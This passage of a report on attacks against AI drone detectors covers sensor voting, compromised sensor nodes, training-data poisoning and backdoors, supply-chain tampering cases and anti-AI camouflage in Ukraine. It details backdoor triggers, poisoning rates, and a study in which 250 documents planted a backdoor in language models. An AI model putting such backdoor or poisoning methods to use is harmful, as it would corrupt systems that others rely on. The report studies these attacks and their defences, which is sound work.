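Suppose that a camera, a radar and a microphone each detect 90 percent of approaching drones, each give a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet periods, and make mistakes independently. The network can raise an alarm when any one sensor reports a drone, when at least two do (a majority vote), or only when all three do.

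| Situation | Any one | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones missed, no attack | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| False alarms, no attack | 3.0% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| Drones missed, one sensor blinded | 1% | 19% | 100% |
| False alarms, one sensor always reporting a drone | 100% | 2.0% | 0.01% |

If the network raises an alarm whenever any one of its three sensors detects a drone, it is hard to blind, but an opponent can easily flood it with false alarms. Requiring all three sensors to agree makes flooding hard, but an opponent can then blind the whole network by blinding one sensor. Majority voting avoids both extremes, although blinding one sensor still makes the network miss about seven times as many drones, because the other two must then both detect the drone.

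Combining sensors brings these benefits only when each sensor's readings are assessed separately. Aboelmagd and colleagues' intrusion detectors combined 31 flight readings and 34 network readings, but processed them all in a single model. The attacker could change many readings at once, and combining them did not prevent the failures.

### Voting and tracking: the 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Zhang and colleagues use the investigators' report on the crash, which did not involve an attack, to show how a system with three kinds of sensor can still fail.

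The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the woman at least six times. With each change, it treated her as a new object and deleted the record of where she had been. When it classified her as "other", it also treated her as stationary. The software therefore never had enough data on her movement to predict that she would cross the car's path.

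A majority vote would probably not have helped, because according to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. They recommend instead that a system track each object over time. The software matches each new sensor report to an object it is already tracking, mainly by position, and keeps the object's history even if its label changes. Uber later made a change of this kind, and the investigators reported that the new software would have prevented the collision.

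The same applies to a network that watches for drones. Suppose its radar reports a bird 600 metres away. One second later its microphones report a drone at 580 metres, and one second after that its camera reports an unknown object at 560 metres. Only one sensor has reported a drone, so a majority vote raises no alarm. But a running track shows one object approaching at 20 metres per second, and the network can point a camera at it or pass it to an operator.

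Zhang and colleagues did not test tracking against an attack. Like the tracker on a drone, the network's tracker should keep following an object through occasional missed detections, but it can also prolong a mistake. If an opponent gets the network to assign a drone's reports to a flock of birds, it may assign later reports to the wrong object too.

### One compromised node out of five

An opponent may also take over a node, one of the sensor stations in a network, by capturing it or by tampering with its hardware before delivery. The opponent can then make the node report anything, without having to fool its model.

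Suppose five nodes estimate how far a drone is from a command post, and the true distance is 500 metres. Four honest nodes report 490, 495, 505 and 510 metres. The compromised node reports 2,000. The mean is

(490 + 495 + 505 + 510 + 2,000) ÷ 5 = 800 metres

The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is 505 metres. If the compromised node reports 0 instead, the mean drops to 400 metres and the median to 495. One compromised node can shift the mean by any amount if it reports a sufficiently extreme number, but the median always stays between 495 and 505 metres, because two honest reports are 495 or lower and two are 505 or higher.

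The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as most nodes are honest. In a network of five nodes, this is true with two compromised nodes, but an opponent who controls three can choose the result. An opponent who can make one device pose as three nodes can do the same without compromising three, so the network also has to verify which node sent each report.

Small false readings are harder to stop, because a check for extreme values won't detect the compromised node if it reports 506 metres every time. The node can do little harm when the other nodes' reports agree closely, but it can do more when those reports are widely spread, as they may be for a faint or distant drone.

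Taking a median or a vote does not help when uncompromised sensors share a blind spot. Five cameras that run the same detector may all miss a drone with the same pattern on it. Using different models offers some protection, but the transfer tests showed that a pattern made for one YOLO version can work on another. Using different kinds of sensor is safer, but they can also fail together, and an opponent who finds a ridge that hides a drone from all of them does not need to attack any model. If a ridge hides the drone from all three sensors in the earlier example on 5 percent of its approaches, even the rule that accepts a detection from any one of them misses 5.1 percent of drones instead of 0.1 percent.

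## Poisoning experiments: corrupting the training data

An opponent who corrupts a detector's training data can give the same blind spot to every drone and camera that runs the detector. The opponent has to get material into the training set and wait for the other side to train on it, but doesn't need the detector's weights, which don't exist yet.

### Wrong labels, altered pictures and triggers

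The simplest way to poison training data is to change its labels. Training brings a model's answers closer to the labels whether or not the labels are true. If someone relabels a third of the tanks in a collection as cars, the model becomes less sure about every tank. Developers can detect this damage by testing the model on correctly labelled pictures.

An attacker can also keep the labels correct and alter the pictures. *TransCAB* (2022) describes an attack that exploits the automatic shrinking of large photographs before training. At full size, each altered photograph showed an ordinary scene in which every object had the right box and name. After shrinking, it also showed a person in a particular T-shirt. That person had no box, so the detector learned to treat people in the shirt as background. The paper reports success rates above 90 percent in real scenes, with 0.14 percent of the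 training data altered. A reviewer who looked at the shrunken pictures would probably have noticed the extra person.

The T-shirt is a trigger, which makes this attack a backdoor. Many backdoors use wrong labels instead: the attacker adds a mark to some pictures and gives them a false label. The training program then looks for the weights *w* that minimise

sum over clean pictures of *L*(*f*(*x*; *w*), *y*) + sum over poisoned pictures of *L*(*f*(*x*′; *w*), *y*′)

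where *x*′ is a picture with the trigger and *y*′ is the attacker's label. A model can make both sums small at once, because the trigger separates the two kinds of picture. Developers normally measure accuracy on pictures without the trigger, so their test covers only the first sum, and a model with a backdoor can pass it. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, trained a detector whose mean average precision on ordinary pictures was 38.0, close to the 39.2 of a clean version. It missed 97 percent of objects that had a small blue square on them.

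### Triggers that work outdoors

Like a crafted input, a trigger is of little use in the field if it exists only as an edit to the digital image. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, therefore tested a patch that an opponent could attach to a tank or a building. The attacker can choose any pattern for a trigger, whereas an ordinary adversarial patch has to contain whatever detail the computation produces. A trigger can therefore be large and plain enough to be recognised despite distance and blur, which caused most of the printed patches in the overhead trials to fail.

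The model still has to learn to recognise the trigger from different distances and angles. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, trained detectors with a trigger in the top left corner of the picture. When they tested it in 144 positions across the picture, it worked about 4 percent of the time on average. A 50-pixel trigger worked in 87 percent of cases at its original size and place, and less often at other sizes. To fix this, they trained with a real object, a mug, shown at several sizes, angles and positions.

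Physical triggers have worked in several tests. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) used everyday objects to hide people from detectors and reported success rates of about 100 percent in most of its filmed scenes, some at long distance or extreme angles. Dunnett and colleagues tested their backdoors on photographs of real traffic signs with a blue square attached. The table compares two of their attacks. In the first, they only poisoned the data, by removing the boxes around marked signs. In the second, they also controlled the training program and added a penalty for recognising marked signs.

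| Detector | Real signs missed, data poisoning only | Real signs missed, control of training |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 15% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1% | 62% |
| DINO (transformer) | 70% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 36% | 66% |

The 1 percent result for Faster R-CNN is also a rough control, because that detector found nearly every sign despite the blue square. The square therefore did not hide signs merely by covering part of them.

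Control of the training program is a strong assumption, although some developers hire outside firms to train their models or start from pretrained ones. Dunnett and colleagues could not reliably make objects disappear by poisoning the data alone, and poisoning a larger share of the pictures mostly reduced the detector's ordinary accuracy. Changing the label a detector gives an object was easier. With only the data poisoned, YOLOv5 gave the attacker's label to 82 percent of the marked real signs and still reported the true label for 22 percent. Faster R-CNN gave the attacker's label to 94 percent but also reported the true label for 99 percent, so a drone's software would have both a correct and an incorrect box for the same object.

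### TNO's test on military vehicles

The TNO study is the most direct test of data poisoning on a military detector. Liezenga and colleagues could not find a suitable public dataset, so they built one, MilCivVeh, from online pictures. It has 1,456 pictures with 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks.

The researchers used a modified version of BadDet, a 2022 attack. They blended a colourful square patch into the top left corner of each poisoned picture and relabelled every object in it as a military truck. They then fine-tuned two pretrained detectors on the resulting dataset and measured how often the detectors classified vehicles as trucks in test pictures with the patch. The ranges below cover nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide.

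| Detector | Share of pictures poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 score on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 95% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The attack required poisoning a large share of the training data, and by the point where it succeeded about half the time, the detector had become visibly worse at normal detection. Larger patches did not consistently work better than smaller ones. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to find a good setting by trial and error, which an outsider could hardly do unnoticed.

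Even the 52 percent figure overstates how well the backdoor worked. In pictures without the patch, the poisoned detectors misclassified other vehicles as trucks about as often as the attack succeeded, or more often. Much of the apparent success therefore probably came from the wrong labels, and the patch may have contributed little. Size-matched controls address the same problem in patch tests. The attack would also be easy to catch by checking labels by hand. If 20 percent of the pictures are mislabelled, a random check of 20 has about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

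MilCivVeh has clear limits as a stand-in for drone footage. Most of its pictures show large vehicles photographed from the ground, and the researchers added every patch digitally.

### How AutoDetect finds patches

Liezenga and colleagues also built a tool to find poisoned pictures before training. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well, but does worse on a patch unlike anything in its training data.

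AutoDetect compares each picture with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, pixel by pixel, and averages the error over every 25-by-25-pixel slice. It does the same for a small set of known clean pictures to learn what range of errors is normal. If the worst slice in a new picture falls too far outside that range, AutoDetect flags the picture. The team trained the autoencoder on COCO and needed only 99 clean pictures to set the normal range for MilCivVeh.

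The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC2007 (everyday photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

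PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where every picture shows nearly the same product. Three other factory-inspection methods did no better than guessing on COCO. PAD, which was designed to locate and remove patches, was so slow that the team ran it on only a tenth of COCO. The TRACE scores come from the TRACE paper itself. TRACE tests how a trained model responds to a picture, so it can be used only after training.

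AutoDetect is much weaker against small patches. With 25-pixel slices, its AUROC on COCO fell to 0.80 for patches 20 pixels wide, 0.53 for 15 pixels and 0.50 for 10 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could poison a model, but in their own attack on YOLOv10, which poisoned 30 percent of the data, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, 39 percent. They have not tested whether removing the flagged pictures stops the attack. A banana patch was also harder to detect than the other two patches, and a T-shirt or a mug might be harder still, because the everyday photographs used to train the autoencoder contain many of them.

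### Experiments in which a few hundred examples were enough

Research on language models suggests that poisoning can work with far less poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed the training text with documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100.

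The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016 percent of the total. For the smallest models the share was about 20 times as large, at 0.0035 percent, but the effect was similar. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share, so collecting more clean data does not automatically protect a larger model. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues, which concluded that an attacker could realistically alter parts of the public web that developers use for training.

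Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The training data also included unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network learned to read a patched 0 to 4 as a 7, but it misread only 9.8 percent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5 percent. Without the patch, it was at most 0.3 percent.

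In the first training set, the false 7s all showed low digits and had the patch, so the network could have linked the false label to either feature. The added pictures showed low digits that were not labelled 7, which made the patch the better predictor of the false label. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s did not have this effect, so the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data.

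Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple formula for the effect. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

*S* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*))

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *S* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. In a language-model experiment with those numbers of examples, the rate of triggered behaviour rose from 0 to 72 percent. The formula is only a sketch, and it does not explain why some models learned the behaviour from a very large number of poisoned examples alone.

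### Why the results differ

Much of the gap between 40 percent and 0.00016 percent comes from the size of the datasets. MilCivVeh has 1,456 pictures, so poisoning 20 to 40 percent of them means altering fewer than 600. That is about the same number of examples as in the digit experiment, and not far from the 250 documents. TNO varied the poisoned share within one small dataset, so its results cannot show whether 300 poisoned pictures would be harmless among 100,000 clean ones.

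The tasks also differ in difficulty. The language model had to link a fixed trigger phrase to gibberish of any kind, whereas a detector has to link a blurred or partly transparent pattern to one particular wrong answer. In TNO's attack, the patch was in the corner of the picture and the vehicles were usually elsewhere, but detectors like YOLO classify an object largely from the part of the picture around it. The T-shirt in *TransCAB* covered much of the person it was meant to hide, which may be why so little poisoned data was enough. Patch position cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the original BadDet attack reached 76 percent on VOC2007 with a patch in the same corner and 30 percent of the data poisoned.

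In tests without the trigger, poisoning had almost no effect on the language models or the digit network. Those tests are therefore good evidence of real backdoors, while TNO's result is better evidence of damage from wrong labels. Neither establishes what a patient attacker could do to a military detector. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes backdoor research on object detectors as in its early stages, and the methods may improve.

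### Battlefield footage as training data

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the training data of rivals such as China and Russia. He thinks a compromised engineer on the other side would be the option most likely to succeed, but also the hardest and riskiest. Universities, contractors and data repositories are other possible routes, but most of these need an intelligence service. A low-budget adversary is more likely to post pictures online, contribute to a public dataset or take paid work labelling images.

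An opponent at the front can also arrange what the other side films, even if that side trains only on its own footage, as with Mushtra-E. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an opponent might put patches on vehicles or buildings it expects the other side to film. They did not test this.

Staging a scene does not change the labels, which makes the opponent's task harder, because TNO's attack and most of the backdoors above relied on wrong labels. The opponent would have to fool the people who draw the boxes, for instance with a dummy good enough to be labelled as a tank, or teach the model something misleading under correct labels. If every tank that an army filmed in one sector had the same white stripe, the army's detector might learn to treat the stripe as evidence for "tank", much as a detector can learn to rely on mud. It might then give lower scores to tanks without the stripe.

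The number of staged scenes this would take is unknown. A camera recording 30 frames a second collects 250 pictures of one vehicle in about eight seconds, but a model probably learns much less from 250 nearly identical frames than from 250 different scenes. The opponent would also have to show real vehicles to the army's drones, and would seldom find out whether the army had used the footage.

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that corrupting data could become a military strategy because armed forces increasingly depend on AI that analyses large amounts of it. The paper gives good evidence for this dependence, citing the US military's use of the Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and similar systems in Russia, China and Israel. Its conclusion that opponents will exploit the dependence is a forecast. The argument also covers attacks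 other than poisoning, such as feeding false reports to a trained system, which can mislead it without changing the model.

Experiments have shown that poisoned data can plant backdoors and that real objects can trigger them. Using staged scenes to poison an army's detector remains conjecture. Conti cites no case of a poisoned military model, and concedes that corrupted data would make misidentification more likely, not certain. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the US Department of Defense has already encountered poisoned models in its own systems.

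### What it costs to check the data

Developers can keep provenance records of who recorded each image, when and with what equipment, and who labelled it. If a source turns out to be corrupt, they can remove all its data and retrain the model. Even good records do not help developers detect a staged scene, because the footage is genuine. Strict rules about sources also exclude many images from the internet, which is a loss for armies that already lack training data.

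Developers can test a model on trusted pictures that have been checked by hand and kept out of training. This reveals damage like that in TNO's experiment, where poisoning 40 percent of the data reduced the F1 score from 94 percent to 75 percent or lower. It does not reveal a backdoor unless the pictures happen to include the trigger. Developers can also train the model further on trusted pictures to try to remove a backdoor. When Dunnett and colleagues tried this with 50 and 100 clean pictures, the model still failed to detect objects marked with the trigger more than 40 percent of the time in most cases. Souly and colleagues found that longer training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor in a language model.

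Automatic screening takes few resources to run, but someone has to check the pictures it flags. TNO tested AutoDetect on collections in which half the pictures were poisoned, and it classified about 95 percent of the VOC2007 pictures correctly. Suppose a collection of 100,000 pictures contains only 250 poisoned ones, and AutoDetect catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 238 poisoned pictures and 4,988 clean ones. Checking them at a minute each would take a person 87 hours, and about 12 poisoned pictures would remain in the collection.

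Developers might also test a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone. This can fail, because in the digit experiment most of the backdoor's effect on other digits appeared only after the team mixed in clean data. A more realistic test would train on the batch together with the rest of the collection, but this requires a full training run for every batch. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source before mixing data, though they have not tested this. In drone footage, these features might include the text that a particular camera prints over its picture.

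## Case reports of compromised parts, software and data links

Tampering with something the other side is about to install takes effect as soon as someone switches it on, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until the other side trains on it. Several cases of such tampering are public, though most of the devices involved contained no trained model.

Many suppliers contribute to a military drone. Its software includes firmware, which is stored in a device to control its hardware, and libraries, which are ready-made code that developers build into their own programs. The table shows who could alter each layer.

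| Layer | What it does | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, cameras and other parts | Record and process the picture | Makers, distributors and anyone who handles a shipment |
| Firmware | Controls the motors, radio and camera | The maker, repair shops and anyone who can connect a cable to the drone |
| Open-source autopilot and vision libraries | Fly the drone and prepare pictures for the model | The volunteers who maintain the code, and anyone who gets a change past them or takes over an account |
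| Pretrained models | Supply the weights that developers start from | Anyone who uploads a model, if a developer chooses it |
| Updates | Replace software after delivery | The maker and anyone who breaks into its update server |

Tampering with files is cheaper than tampering with parts, because one altered file reaches every drone that installs it, while an attacker has to alter each camera separately. Public code and models are the easiest layers for an outsider to reach. But the outsider cannot choose who downloads the altered file, and a developer may prefer a different model or reject the altered one after testing.

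### Predator video on a $26 program

An opponent can listen to the radio link between a drone and its base without touching the drone. In 2009, militants in Iraq were watching live video from US Predator drones using SkyGrabber, a program sold online for $25.95. *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Small Wars Journal, 2009) relays the original Wall Street Journal report, in which senior defence and intelligence officials said that the militants had Iranian backing and that some of the aircraft used an unprotected link. According to *Militants Hack Unencrypted Drone Feeds* (Mark, 2009), the Pentagon confirmed the interception, but officials said there was no proof that the militants had altered any flight.

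The Daily Beast (2009) reported that the US government had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* reports that the military learned otherwise in December 2008, when it captured a militant whose laptop contained recorded drone video.

Yu and colleagues class eavesdropping as a passive attack, because the eavesdropper gathers information without disturbing the link. It could help someone mislead a model, though it doesn't do so itself. Intercepted video would supply the kind of overhead pictures that Du and colleagues used to compute their patches. If the drone's software draws its detection boxes on the video before transmission, the eavesdropper can also see whether the detector has found a truck, feedback that someone hiding a truck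 usually lacks. Encrypting the link removes both advantages.

### Explosives in pagers and goggles

In September 2024, Israel attacked the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah with thousands of pagers and walkie-talkies packed with explosives. The War Zone's *Explosive-Laden Goggles Sent To Russian FPV Drone Operators* reports that the attack killed more than two dozen Hezbollah members and wounded thousands. Putting explosives into thousands of working devices and getting them to one organisation without raising suspicion took a state's resources. The attack is by far the most damaging of the cases here.

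A smaller attack of the same kind targeted Russian drone pilots, who watch their drone's video through goggles. In early February 2025, The War Zone reported that Russian officials were investigating a shipment of goggles containing explosives, and that investigators had reportedly intervened before any exploded. Later accounts contradict this. Euromaidan Press (2025) cites a Telegram channel's claim that Russian units received about 80 sets and that explosions injured at least eight operators. Romanenko (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence operation caused explosions in Russian FPV drone goggles*, cites intelligence sources who credit Ukraine's military intelligence agency. A source in the agency gave The Kyiv Independent a similar account, reported in *Ukraine behind FPV goggles explosions in Russia, source claims*, but the newspaper could not verify it.

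Accounts from both sides agree that someone sent the goggles, so that is fairly well established. The injury count comes from one Telegram channel, and the claim of responsibility comes from anonymous officials who had an interest in taking credit.

Eighty sets of consumer goggles cost far less than the pager operation, and gaining access was the difficult part. According to the Telegram channel, all the goggles came from one anonymous person, who gave them to several volunteer organisations as humanitarian aid. The Kyiv Independent's source says the volunteers who donated the goggles were working with the agency. An army that depends on gifts would be just as exposed to a donated drone with altered software.

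### Firmware, captured drones and updates

Russia and Ukraine both use consumer drones from the Chinese company DJI. Russian developers distribute a replacement firmware called "1001", which removes DJI's flight limits, makes the drones more resistant to satellite-navigation spoofing and lets them use larger batteries. Service centres install it using laptops that receive it from remote servers. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that unidentified hackers broke into the servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and disabled the system.

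The developers say that about 200,000 drones have received the firmware, so someone who altered it unnoticed could have reached a very large fleet. They acknowledge no effect other than the interruption, and say that the firmware was intact and the risk of malicious code was "extremely low". They had an interest in saying so, but still advised operators to disconnect the laptops as a precaution.

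The Record also reports that in 2022 Ukraine accused Russian hackers of sending malware to steal information from Delta, the system that combines data from drones, satellites, surveillance cameras and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Ukrainian officials said they stopped the campaign while the hackers were still preparing it.

An army can also plant malware on its own drones and let the enemy collect them. SAN's *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* describes programs that damage the USB port of a computer or drone, block reprogramming, or let someone take over the drone remotely. The evidence is weak. Another Euromaidan Press article, relaying a Forbes analysis, traces the claim to a video in a Reddit post. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua quotes a similar claim from the Telegram channel of a Russian project that trains drone operators.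 Both the video and the Telegram post appear to come from the Russian side.

If the claim is true, the method suits a low-budget adversary, because copying the malware to another drone costs almost nothing and the enemy carries it to its own workshop. The Forbes analysis suggests that one aim is to stop Russian engineers from studying the drones. That would also protect the weights of any onboard detector, which an opponent needs to make the most effective adversarial patches.

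The case closest to an attack on a drone's AI became public in November 2026. Quantum Systems, a Munich company, supplies drones to Ukraine and the German armed forces. Anadolu Agency's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı*, citing Der Spiegel, reports that attackers entered the company's network and put malware into an update for Qbase, the program that plans the drones' missions. The company confirmed that it had detected an attack by hostile actors in late October. Federalna's *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (2026) reports that three German security agencies joined the investigation and that nobody had identified the attackers.

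The reports differ on how far the malware got. Federalna mentions only the company's internal update server. Kommersant's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026) says the false update reached servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers before a check there caught it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update*, calls the attack a failure and repeats the company's assurance that there is "no risk". These accounts are compatible if the check stopped the update before it did any harm. The Bundeswehr still temporarily grounded all its drones from the company, so the attackers took a fleet out of service without having to make any drone malfunction.

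Бабич (2026), in *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки*, mentions a hacking group called GhostShell that has targeted Ukrainian defence and procurement bodies since February 2026 by posing as a maker of interceptor drones.

### No public case of an altered vision model

All these attacks would have worked just as well on devices without a trained model. They are good evidence that opponents can reach parts, firmware servers and updates, but they don't show how easily someone can mislead a model by those routes. None of them involves a deliberately altered perception model in a fielded drone, and there appears to be no public report of such a case. Wilson and Donnelly describe a hypothetical attack in which someone changes the targeting weights of a drone swarm so that it strikes civilian infrastructure.

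The Quantum Systems case suggests one way such an attack could happen. If the maker delivers mission-planning updates and detectors through the same server, someone who can put malware into an update might also be able to replace a detector. The attacker would still need to build a replacement that passes the maker's tests and fails when the attacker wants it to.

Publishing a tampered pretrained model is a cheaper route. Some model file formats can hold commands as well as weights, and a computer that loads such a file may run the commands. An attacker can use them as ordinary malware, which could steal data from the developer's computer even if the developer never used the model. Developers can avoid this malware by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers.

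The second way is to plant a backdoor in the weights. A virus scanner finds nothing suspicious because the file contains only numbers, and nobody can tell what millions of weights do by reading them. Someone who publishes a model also controls how it was trained, and this control made the backdoors in Dunnett and colleagues' traffic-sign tests more effective.

A drone maker would normally train the downloaded model further on its own pictures. In the same study, backdoors often survived such training on up to 100 clean pictures, but a maker would probably use thousands, which might weaken a backdoor much more. The attacker would also have to find out which drones used the model to know where to display the trigger.

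### Signatures, inventories and inspection

A digital signature protects a file on its way from the maker to the drone. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The drone computes the fingerprint of the file it receives and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. If someone has changed even one weight in a detector, the fingerprint no longer matches and the drone can refuse the file.

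A signature check detects only changes made after signing. It would have exposed the malware in the Qbase case if the attackers merely swapped a file on the update server, but not if they had reached the system where the company builds and signs its software, because the malware would then have carried a valid signature. A maker that unknowingly builds on a public model with a backdoor will sign the backdoor too. Pilots who replace the maker's firmware, as Russian units do with 1001, lose any assurance the maker's signature gave and have to trust the people who wrote the replacement.

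An inventory lists what a product contains. For software, it records each library and its version. For a model, it can record the pretrained model that the developers started from, the data they used and who did the training. Suppose an army flies 40 types of drone, and someone finds a backdoor in a public detector. If the army has inventories, it can look up which types use that detector and ground only those, instead of having to question every maker or ground the whole fleet. But an inventory doesn't reveal tampering that nobody has discovered, and it depends on what suppliers know and declare. Donated equipment may come without one.

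Inspection on arrival is the only control that stopped an attack, according to the reports. Kommersant writes that a check on the customers' side caught the false Qbase update, and The War Zone's sources say that Russian investigators found the first goggles in time. A model is harder to inspect than a pair of goggles, because an inspector who opens the goggles can see the explosive, while a detector with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests.

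### US restrictions on foreign parts

The United States also tries to control where drones and their parts come from. Nearly every product that emits radio signals needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before going on sale there, and the FCC cannot approve products on its Covered List. On 22 December 2025, it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. The law firm Steptoe's note *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* points out that drones are the only category of device for which the list explicitly includes components.

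An FCC (2026) notice dated 21 July sets out the exceptions. Drones and components that the US military has cleared for purchase, known as the Blue UAS list, are exempt until 1 January 2028. So are products that count as American-made, for which at least 65 percent of the components by value must come from the United States. Other foreign products can receive conditional approval from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security. The approval does not expire as long as the maker keeps to a plan for moving production to the United States and the product passes updated vetting. Foreign-made toy drones are also exempt.

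The ban applies to new models. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that companies may keep importing and selling devices that the FCC approved before it changed the list. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) asked for comments on a wider ban that would also stop sales of some older foreign models the agency considers military-grade, including drones that fly in swarms or carry thermal cameras or lidar. The wider ban would not apply to purchases for the federal government or to drones that people already own.

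Rules about origin also depend on honest declarations. On the same day, the FCC began proceedings to revoke two approvals it had given Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States.

Since 13 October 2026, a separate rule has covered "logic-bearing" components inside other companies' products. It bars a device if the component's maker would be unable to get approval for that kind of device. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC soon used the rule against two products with components from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei. The rule applies only to components from makers that the Covered List identifies, but no central list shows whose components trigger it, so manufacturers have to work this out themselves.

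These restrictions make it harder for a foreign supplier to hide something in the camera or radio of a new American drone, but they offer much less protection against a tampered model. A drone with only American parts can still run a detector with a backdoor, because a developer can load tampered weights onto a chip from any country. The restrictions also don't stop hackers from breaking into a trusted supplier's servers, as hackers did at Quantum Systems.

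### Why most tampering would stay out of the news

The pagers and goggles became news because they exploded or because someone found the explosives before they went off. An altered detector would leave far fewer traces. Distribution shift alone can make a model miss many more targets, as it did with Zvook's acoustic model in combat zones, so an operator whose detector misses a truck has little reason to suspect tampering.

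Both sides also choose what to publish. The Record calls the 1001 case one of the rare times a Russian military developer has publicly admitted an intrusion. The US military found the intercepted Predator video a year before the public heard about it. Attackers have good reason to keep quiet about tampering that still works, and they gain little by announcing failed attempts. Ukrainian intelligence sources claimed responsibility for the goggles only after news of them was out.

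Nobody outside the organisations involved knows how many attempts there have been, so these cases cannot give a success rate for any layer of the supply chain. The lack of a public case with an altered vision model may mean that few have tried, or that successful tampering has been mistaken for ordinary error. The first explanation seems more likely for low-budget adversaries, because they would have to tamper with a model months in advance and might never learn whether it had worked.

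## Observations from the war in Ukraine: paint, decoys and dummies

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks covered in bold white patterns began to circulate on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling leaf shapes. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres. They resemble the dazzle paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British warships in 1917, which made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's course and speed.

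Pro-Russian bloggers say the paint is meant to confuse drones that use AI, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a repost of a France 24 report. One blogger names the Hornet, a US-made drone that Ukraine began using against Russian supply routes that spring. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* explains that the Hornet's software can pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm or change, and that one operator can supervise several drones. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation platform, said a human always authorises the strike.

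A human operator can see a striped truck more easily than a plain green one. The paint could still help if the operator relies on software to point out trucks, which is more likely when one person supervises several drones than when a pilot watches one video feed. Newdick also presumes that the paint is meant to prevent detection while a drone searches on its own, before the final attack.

### A truck unlike the training pictures

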